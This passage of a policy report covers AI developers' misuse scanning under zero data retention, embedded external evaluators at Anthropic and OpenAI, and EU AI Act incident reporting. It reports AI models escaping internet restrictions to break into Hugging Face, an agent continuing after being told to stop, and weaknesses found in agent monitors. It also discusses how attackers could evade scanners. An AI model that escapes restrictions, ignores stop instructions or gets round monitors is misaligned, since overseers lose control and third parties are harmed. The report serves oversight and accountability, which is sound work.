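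Anthropic could also compare customers' replies. Suppose one alert in ten is genuine, so an honest team dismisses nine in ten. About 12% of honest firms would then dismiss all of their first twenty alerts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a firm that did this would not necessarily be dishonest. After fifty alerts the figure falls to about 0.5%. A large bank might receive fifty alerts in a reasonable time, but a small company might never receive that many, and its honesty would remain impossible to judge this way.

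The calculation assumes that alerts are independent and that every firm has the same share of genuine ones, but a company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses will cause far more false alarms than an insurer. A dishonest firm could also confirm a few minor cases to look normal. Comparing replies could identify customers for Anthropic to question, but would be weak grounds for accusing any of them.

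A customer that holds the records and the keys could also hide data from a scan by deleting the records or withdrawing the keys beforehand. The software would presumably detect the missing data, and the developer could suspend access until the customer explained. Neither company has published how it handles such gaps. This matters more for customers approved through an intermediary. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to other companies' products built on Claude, and it may know little about the organisations that use them.

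### Alerts without text

The developer can't check whether the software was right from a category and a severity alone. Gogia told CBINEWS that the design is feasible, since the security industry has worked with such derived signals for a generation, and that verification is the hard part. He also warned that PSP is not a forensic record, and said OpenAI has not claimed it is one. In his view, someone still has to investigate under ZDR, but that work moves to the customer.

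For harms the scanner already recognises, the developer loses less than it might seem when its staff cannot read the text. The software reads the full text, so its alerts draw on more evidence than they contain. The customer's staff can then correct the scanner's mistakes using knowledge the developer lacks. For example, a bank's security chief knows whether an alert came from her team testing its own network, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess.

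New kinds of harm are a more serious problem. Anthropic's September account of the attacks on roughly 50 organisations included details that one could learn only by reading what the agents did. If every customer used EFS, Anthropic would need a victim or a cooperative customer to supply that text. Anthropic has also promised not to use the stored data to train its classifiers, which protects customers but leaves the company without examples that could make the scanner more accurate.

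Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to detect. Each customer's storage contains only its own traffic, so an attacker who divides the work between stolen accounts at five companies leaves a fifth of the evidence in each. Anthropic could look for similar alerts arriving at about the same time, if each company's share of the activity was suspicious enough to trigger one. It has not said whether its software compares data from different customers in any other way.

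### Organisations without a security team

Help Net Security pointed out that under EFS the customer becomes responsible for staffing the alert queue. The customer also has to manage storage, keys and access rules, and have someone ready to answer within a week. The storage should cost little, and Turow told Metz he expected the fees to be "immaterial", but the customer needs staff who can tell an attack from authorised testing and have clearance to read the material.

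A large bank employs security analysts around the clock. A law firm with twelve lawyers has the same duty to its clients but may have only one part-time technician. It could hire an outside security company, but that company's analysts would then read privileged conversations, which is what the firm was trying to avoid. A partner in the firm could read them instead, but she may not recognise an attack. Help Net Security described the customers that commented on EFS's design as a self-selected group of large buyers.

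Small organisations can use standard retention, under which the developer's reviewers do this work. Many will find that safer, because alerts sent to their own staff may go unread. Those whose professional duties rule out standard retention will have to use older Claude models or another developer that offers ZDR. Developers could help by telling customers in advance roughly how many alerts to expect and by explaining the suspected pattern plainly in each one. For the smallest firms, a bar association or hospital group could run a shared review team bound by the same professional secrecy as its members.

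### What reaches anyone else

By default, neither system sends anything to a regulator, an incident database or a researcher. Both companies designed their systems to catch misuse while reassuring customers, and a customer would be unlikely to accept a system that automatically reported alerts to the authorities. The customer may choose to share an alert, but the contract clauses that made the bank's lawyer cautious would apply. A technical assessment by the developer's software could count as information that the bank should have understood to be confidential.

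EFS is still an improvement on ZDR for regulators that can inspect an organisation's records. A bank examiner could ask to see the past year's Safety Cases and how the bank resolved them, which would show whether anyone was reading the alerts. Under ZDR alone, the bank might have no such records.

Developers could also tell the public more with little harm to their customers. Anthropic could publish how many Safety Cases its software created in each category, what share customers confirmed and how many replies came late, broken down by model version. Counts across hundreds of organisations would reveal nothing about any one of them, provided Anthropic combined categories with very few cases. Knowing about a sudden rise in agents exceeding their instructions after a new release would help every organisation running that model and researchers who study such failures. Neither company has announced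 figures of this kind.

### What anyone has tested

The public evidence that either system works comes mainly from the developers and customers they selected. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, and OpenAI tried PSP with early customers. The statements from large companies in Anthropic's announcement are mostly about custody of data. A typical one reads, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Such statements are good evidence that the design meets regulated buyers' needs, but they don't show how many attacks it would catch.

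Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said after the September announcement that the system's ability to detect abuse, reduce false alarms and satisfy regulators would need evaluation once it operated at a larger scale. The press coverage of the two launches cites no independent test, and neither developer's announcement included a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

Customers can check the promise of confidentiality more easily than the promise of detection. A bank, for example, can look in its own storage, read its cloud company's log of key use and, if private inference becomes available, compare fingerprints. To check detection, a tester would have to stage attacks and count the alerts. They could create artificial accounts, spread a simulated break-in across many requests and vary the time between them. The share of break-ins detected at each interval would show how much an attacker gains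 by waiting, and running ordinary security work through the same accounts would show how often the software flags legitimate activity.

Such a test would not need real customer data, but it would need the developer's permission, since a successful simulated attack would breach terms like OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards. The tester would also need to know which attacks triggered an alert and which did not, and the developer may be unwilling to publish that list because real attackers could use it.

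## Outside evaluators admitted under confidentiality agreements

An evaluator can get the permission and information that such tests need by signing a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Until 2026, evaluators who did this mostly tested models from their own offices. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let small teams work on site, where they can see how the company trains, uses and supervises its models. These teams learn much more than other outside monitors, but the developer can stop them from publishing some of what they learn.

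### Testing from outside and working inside

Usually, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, often shortly before release. The evaluator sends the model tasks through a programming interface like the one customers use, records the responses and reports what the model can do. Sometimes the developer switches off safeguards for the test so the evaluator can measure what the model would do without them.

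Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of this kind come too late and cover too little. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, points out that some of the most serious risks arise while the developer's staff use a model, often long before release. Other risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model, which nobody can inspect through a programming interface.

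An embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's and usually works at the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how such an evaluator can draw on the company's systems, staff and documents, and check each against the others. For example, a test may reveal gaps in software that is documented as monitoring every agent, and an engineer may know of a problem that nobody wrote down. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because remote testing often involves sending passwords and sensitive material over the internet.

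Suppose an evaluator wanted to know why an agent might keep working after being told to stop, as the bank's refund agent did. From outside the company, she could run the model a few hundred times on an artificial queue of disputed payments and count the failures. Inside, she could also test versions of the model saved during training to find out when the behaviour first appeared, check whether any training task had rewarded the model for finishing regardless of instructions, and ask the engineers whether they had seen the fault before.

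METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Such reviews take less of the developer's time than having an evaluator work in its office, but the evaluator sees only what the company hands over and cannot compare it with what happens there.

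### The pilots of 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) published an account of the first embedded evaluation of a leading developer's internal systems. One of its researchers had spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. He found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours.

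The researcher wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic. Only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published more of the findings in May. A single person examined some of the company's monitoring, and the two sides had only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR's public account describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness.

The next evaluation followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around internet restrictions during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the models had behaved. The two nonprofits planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

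The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

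A third pilot became public only in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a study from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They too found several weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

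In both exercises that looked for weaknesses, one or two people found several in about three weeks. This suggests that the developers' own testing had missed a good deal, though nobody can tell from such short visits how much remained. Both studies described systems that were still changing. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the pilot, and the evaluators' findings applied only to the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

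### Protecting secrets on site

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Besides reading documents, an evaluator can learn how engineers approach a problem, overhear a conversation in the next room or notice an unrelated project. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards against this, many borrowed from other industries. Most of these safeguards also make the evaluator's work harder.

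**Company devices.** Evaluators work on computers that the developer owns and controls. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the devices never left the premises. This makes files hard to copy, but the evaluators depend on the company to install whatever they need, and their colleagues elsewhere cannot rerun an analysis to check it. Evaluators can negotiate exceptions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will be able to use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

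A company employee escorts the evaluators, as in the same pilot. This slows the work and can affect what people are willing to say. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is weak may not want to say so in front of a colleague who reports to management. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Under limited and logged access, the developer opens only the systems that the review needs, records what the evaluator does with them and can cut off access quickly. The log can expose an evaluator who browses outside the agreed subject, but managers could also use it to see which records interest her and prepare their answers. If the limits are too tight, she cannot pursue an unexpected finding.

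The developer's lawyers may screen an evaluator's notes before the notes leave the building, or an independent party may hold them. Courts have a strict version of this rule for patent cases. In northern California, the opposing side's experts read a company's source code on secured computers, may not take copies away, and leave a record of every inspection. Screening delays the evaluator's report and gives the developer some control over the evidence behind it. If the developer later disputes a finding, the evaluator may no longer have the notes to defend it.

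The METR team at Anthropic is walled off from the rest of METR, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This limits how many people could leak a secret, but it also makes the team's findings harder to review, because METR staff outside Anthropic may not see the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that an evaluator's staff outside the developer periodically conduct such reviews, in case the embedded staff have grown too close to their hosts.

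**Waiting periods.** An evaluator may have to wait, perhaps a year, before joining one of the developer's competitors. Similar rules apply to some senior bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. A waiting period before joining the developer itself reduces the incentive for evaluators to be lenient in the hope of a job there. Either rule limits the evaluator's career options and makes it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

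Another proposal, according to Reuters, would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but few organisations are qualified for this work. If each could study only one developer at a time, it would be harder to find out whether two developers had the same weakness.

A safeguard's burden on evaluators is reasonable when it lets a developer show something it would otherwise withhold. Company devices and restrictions on copying probably meet that test, because they control what leaves the building and place few limits on what an evaluator can look at. Escorts at interviews are harder to justify, since the employees already know the secrets they would discuss. A waiting period and a confidentiality agreement would protect most of what they told the evaluator.

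### Who decides what gets published

Embedded evaluators normally give the developer their full findings. The terms determine what the public sees, and they range from full approval by the developer to free publication. The table also includes the broad right to redact that developers used in several reviews in 2026.

| Publication terms | What the developer can do | What readers learn about missing material | Example |
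|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Block any part of the report | Only what the developer allows | Anthropic's terms for new evaluators |
| Broad redaction | Remove any information that is not public | Depends on the agreement | METR's November report on Anthropic; the summer pilot at OpenAI |
| Narrow redaction | Remove only agreed kinds of secrets | That something is missing, and whether it affected the conclusions | Anthropic's current terms for METR |
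| Free publication | Comment before or after publication | Nothing is missing | None among the embedded evaluations described here |

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a model ignores an instruction to stop in 3% of long runs, and traces the fault to a particular training method. If the developer has to approve her report, it can refuse, and a bank that uses the model will learn nothing about the fault. With narrow redaction, she can publish the 3% figure but has to remove the training method. She can state in the report that the removed passage explains the cause and does not change the figure. The bank gets the information it needs, though it has to trust her about the cause.

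If evaluators could publish freely, anyone could check the explanation, but competitors could also use the training method, and the developer might withhold such records from the next evaluator. An evaluator who can publish everything may therefore learn less than one who accepts narrow redactions. Keeping the redactions narrow is the harder task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting them to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" could cover most of what a developer does, so it matters that his proposal also rules out removing a finding because it is unfavourable.

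The evaluator's statement about redactions guards against abuse of that right. METR's agreements usually let it disclose whether the developer removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what is missing. A typical statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* is that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues observe that the same report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The statement also relies on METR's judgement of what matters, and a reader with different concerns might have judged differently.

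In METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it removed. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

Some agreements could also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication after seeing the findings but requires the evaluator to disclose that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part. It would also keep the worst findings from the public, although readers who knew a review had ended without a report would have some reason to be suspicious.

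Developers and evaluators could avoid some disputes by sorting information in advance by who may see it and when. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers publish a general description of the tasks they give their own models and share the details of how the models fit into their work with trusted third parties. Some secrets need only a delay before publication. For example, a developer could tell auditors immediately how a new model relates to its earlier ones and tell the public a little later.

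### The negotiations of October 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the industry, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators employee-like access too, and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Neither company had yet agreed detailed terms.

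Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, much as vendor terms restrict user organisations.

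Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

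The companies confirmed part of the story themselves. Anthropic openly acknowledged a right to approve new evaluators, and OpenAI acknowledged a right to redact. The anonymous accounts are the only evidence for what either side demanded on a particular day, and the people who gave them may have had an interest in the outcome.

Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be safe from retaliation. The letter isn't binding, but a small nonprofit can cite it when a much larger company proposes weaker terms.

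METR and Redwood said they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

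This admission hurts the evaluators' reputation, so it is probably sincere. It does not suggest that OpenAI threatened them. They worried about whether any developer would admit evaluators after the next accident, and for organisations that depend on invitations, that is a worry about future access. Softened wording leaves no visible redaction, so a rule about disclosing redactions cannot reveal it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

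Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR's team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

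The terms for METR are much better than those Reuters had described, and the press attention may have helped. The lowest tier still has a flaw because Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves up, which gives a new evaluator who wants better access a reason not to annoy it. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by fixing in advance how long the lowest tier lasts, or by letting an evaluator publish a refusal.

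### A report without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of how redaction affects a report. Anthropic gave METR internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's unofficial summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

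METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers don't have most of the reasons for believing this estimate, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

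METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to read it. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot offer their own reading of evidence on which experts could reasonably disagree. Even METR's staff did not all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

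Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for speeding up, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, because if faster progress is dangerous, publishing ways to achieve it is too. But it also serves Anthropic's business interest, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions safety alone would have justified. METR could help by separating the redacted evidence that would speed up competitors from the evidence that would not.

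METR's access was still valuable because it included the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

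METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe at the time, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider without METR's access could not have made that comparison. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information but let METR publish this conclusion, so it did not use its power to hide every unwelcome finding.

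### Records that a court could demand

Confidentiality agreements do not stop a court from ordering an evaluator to hand over its records. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that Capital One, an American bank, produce a consultant's report on a data breach. An embedded evaluator's notes could be just as useful to an opponent in a lawsuit. They might show that a developer's monitoring missed something the company had publicly claimed it would catch, and they might show when its managers learned of the failure.

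California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Lawyers in such a case might ask for records like the notes that METR and Redwood took at OpenAI.

Fear that an evaluator's notes will be demanded in a lawsuit could discourage developers from admitting evaluators, or lead them to withhold incident reports and board minutes. A developer that never admits evaluators creates no such notes, so companies that do admit them carry a legal risk that the others avoid. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any demand for the notes, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. These steps protect trade secrets but do not stop the other side's lawyers from reading the notes.

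An evaluator could also keep fewer notes, which would leave less to hand over. She would then have less evidence to defend her findings, and deleting records after a lawsuit becomes likely can be illegal. A court order may be the public's only way to see evidence that a developer has redacted, but it would come years late and only if somebody sued.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Developers decide which organisations to admit, and that choice may influence the findings. A company could pick evaluators who are friendly, inexperienced or too busy to be thorough. It could also commission a review only when it expects a good result, which Charnock and colleagues identify as a weakness of one-off evaluations. Readers would then get a misleading picture even from honest reports, because the reviews that would have gone badly never took place.

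OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on its premises, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a developer could use the same right to turn away an experienced critic unless the agreement requires it to give a reason.

The available evidence does not suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen evaluators who are reluctant to criticize them. METR published findings that embarrassed both companies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's partners credible, although he thinks the company has fallen short of its pledge. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

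Faculty, the commercial firm that Anthropic announced in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, and a consultancy may hope for other work from an AI developer. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A firm can support that trust by disclosing every contract it has with the company it evaluates. Government could also take the choice of evaluator away from developers, as some laws on audits begin to do, or an independent body could assign evaluators from an approved list.

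### The arrangements in place by late November 2026

The two companies have now announced embedded or related work with six organisations. The table summarises what they have published about it.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main terms | State in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access roughly equal to Anthropic's risk assessment teams; narrow redactions | Began by 15 October |
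| SecureBio for Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Lowest tier; Anthropic must approve publication | Reviewing the August report |
| Faculty for Anthropic | Model tests, including whether models behave as intended | More limited access and publication rights than METR's | Early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their controls | Six people for four months; agreed models and claims only | Announced |
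| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments | Announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models | Due to start in early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Announced |

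Alignment here means whether a model does what its developer intends, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. If all six people on Apollo's team worked full time, that team alone would put in about 100 weeks of work in total, compared with three weeks for the METR researcher at Anthropic in March. None of the teams appears to have published findings from these new arrangements yet. McCandlish described METR's November report as separate work that began earlier.

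In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the unpublished material and share their reasoned conclusions. METR's team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, and METR has promised to describe the limits on its access in its report.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)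 treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI before discussing it with Apollo. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally.

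Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages often show what engineers thought before they wrote the official account. They also contain gossip, personal matters and plans for unrelated products, so there is a case for searching them by subject instead of opening them all. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

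Transluce has published the most detailed terms. It can ask OpenAI for more access at any time and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The worst restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about the models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. If it found serious deception in such a model, it could not tell the public, even though the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

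OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives confidential findings to people who could act on them, without revealing them to competitors. How much it helps depends on whether the committee is willing to overrule management, which outsiders may never learn.

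Transluce does not call this employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not meet Altman's September pledge. The pilot may lead to something better, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. Its details are not final, and OpenAI could still decide that the pilot was enough.

### What embedded evaluators can learn about customers' systems

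None of the published arrangements covers the systems that user organisations run. Apollo will study training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and Transluce will study OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic bars METR from all customer data. Charnock and colleagues also focus on internal use, where the risks are urgent and the developer controls all the records.

They do mention studying models after release. Software could read large numbers of transcripts from internal and external use and calculate how often a model misbehaves, while people check a small sample. But the developer has no transcripts from a customer with zero data retention, and under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the text stays in the customer's own storage. An evaluator at the developer could examine how the company handles alerts and complaints, but not the 31 refunds.

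She could help the bank in two other ways that would not need its consent. She could recreate its agent with invented customers and test whether the model stops when told to. She could also run simulated attacks to check the developer's scanning software, and publish the detection rate without listing the attacks the software missed.

An evaluator would need both the bank's logs and the developer's records to find out what went wrong at the bank. She would have to sign agreements with both companies, each with its own rules on what she may publish, and either company could block the part of the explanation based on its records. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced an evaluation of this kind.

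## Laws that require disclosure or protect secrecy

An evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the developer, but a law can require disclosure regardless of the contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, so a legal duty to report would have settled the question that held up the bank's lawyer. The EU has the most extensive reporting duties, but the most important ones don't start until December 2027. American states have acted sooner, though their laws cover only the companies that build the most powerful models.

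### One serious incident under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, policing and judging whether someone can repay a loan. Paying refunds is not on the list, so under these rules the bank would not have to report its runaway agent to anyone.

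Suppose a bank buys a system from a developer to decide loan applications. An employee notices that it is rejecting applicants with foreign-sounding names and tells it to stop, but it rejects 31 more before a colleague shuts it off. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, gives the current definition of a serious incident. It covers malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by ethnic origin would be such a breach.

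Article 26 requires the bank to monitor the system by following the developer's instructions for use. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products). When it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If the bank can't reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duty to report. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the financial sector's own rules on internal governance, but that exception refers only to monitoring, so the bank would apparently still have to report the incident.

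The bank must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent it controls them. Developers usually keep prompts and responses for only 30 days. The six-month requirement would have prevented the first gap in the refund case, where nobody had switched on recording.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data that "may be provided by deployers", so much depends on the contract. The bank has to report the incident, but Article 72 doesn't oblige it to hand over the applications and the system's answers. A developer that has agreed to zero data retention could therefore meet its monitoring duty while collecting very little of that text. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission no longer has to issue binding rules on what a monitoring plan must contain, which were due by February 2026.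 It now has to issue only guidance, by September 2027.

Under Article 73 the developer must report to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It must do so within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other cases, including the bank's. The first report may be incomplete. The period runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If a court read that phrase strictly, a bank that kept the news to itself for a week would use up nearly half of the developer's 15 days. The Commission's draft guidance, summarised in Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, addresses when a developer becomes aware.

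The developer must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule matters more for AI than for most products because a developer can replace a model overnight, and nobody could then reproduce the failure on the version that caused it.

Where the report goes depends on who developed the general-purpose model and the lending system built on it. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that developed both sends its report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office passes the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the representative were in Dublin and the rejected applicants were in Warsaw, the Irish authority would receive the information this way, while the Polish authority would depend on the notice from the bank.

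If the bank built the lending system itself on a developer's general model, it would be the provider under the Act and would have to report its own incident. The model's developer must agree in writing to supply the information and technical access that the bank needs to comply. However, a company that sells a complete general-purpose AI system doesn't have to help a customer that turns that system into a high-risk one if the company has clearly prohibited this.

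### What the authorities may pass on

A national authority can see far more than an outside evaluator usually can. It has a right to the developer's documentation and training data. It also has a right to the source code if it has exhausted other methods of judging whether the system complies and still needs the code. If it cannot get information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

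Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets and confidential business information secret, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports, and the Act's public database lists registered high-risk systems but not their failures. The AI Office must publish its decisions on companies that break the rules, including their names and any penalties. If a company quietly fixes a problem and no decision follows, the public may never learn about the incident.

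Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act, including a rejected applicant, can complain to an authority. Under Article 86, applicants seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can also ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. But the bank may not know why the model treated foreign names differently.

### When the EU duties start

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The table gives the resulting dates.

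| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Authorities' duty of confidentiality (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| User organisations' monitoring and reporting (Article 26), for listed uses such as lending | 2 December 2027 |
| User organisations' monitoring and reporting (Article 26), for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
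| Developers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | In practice, the same two dates as Article 26 |

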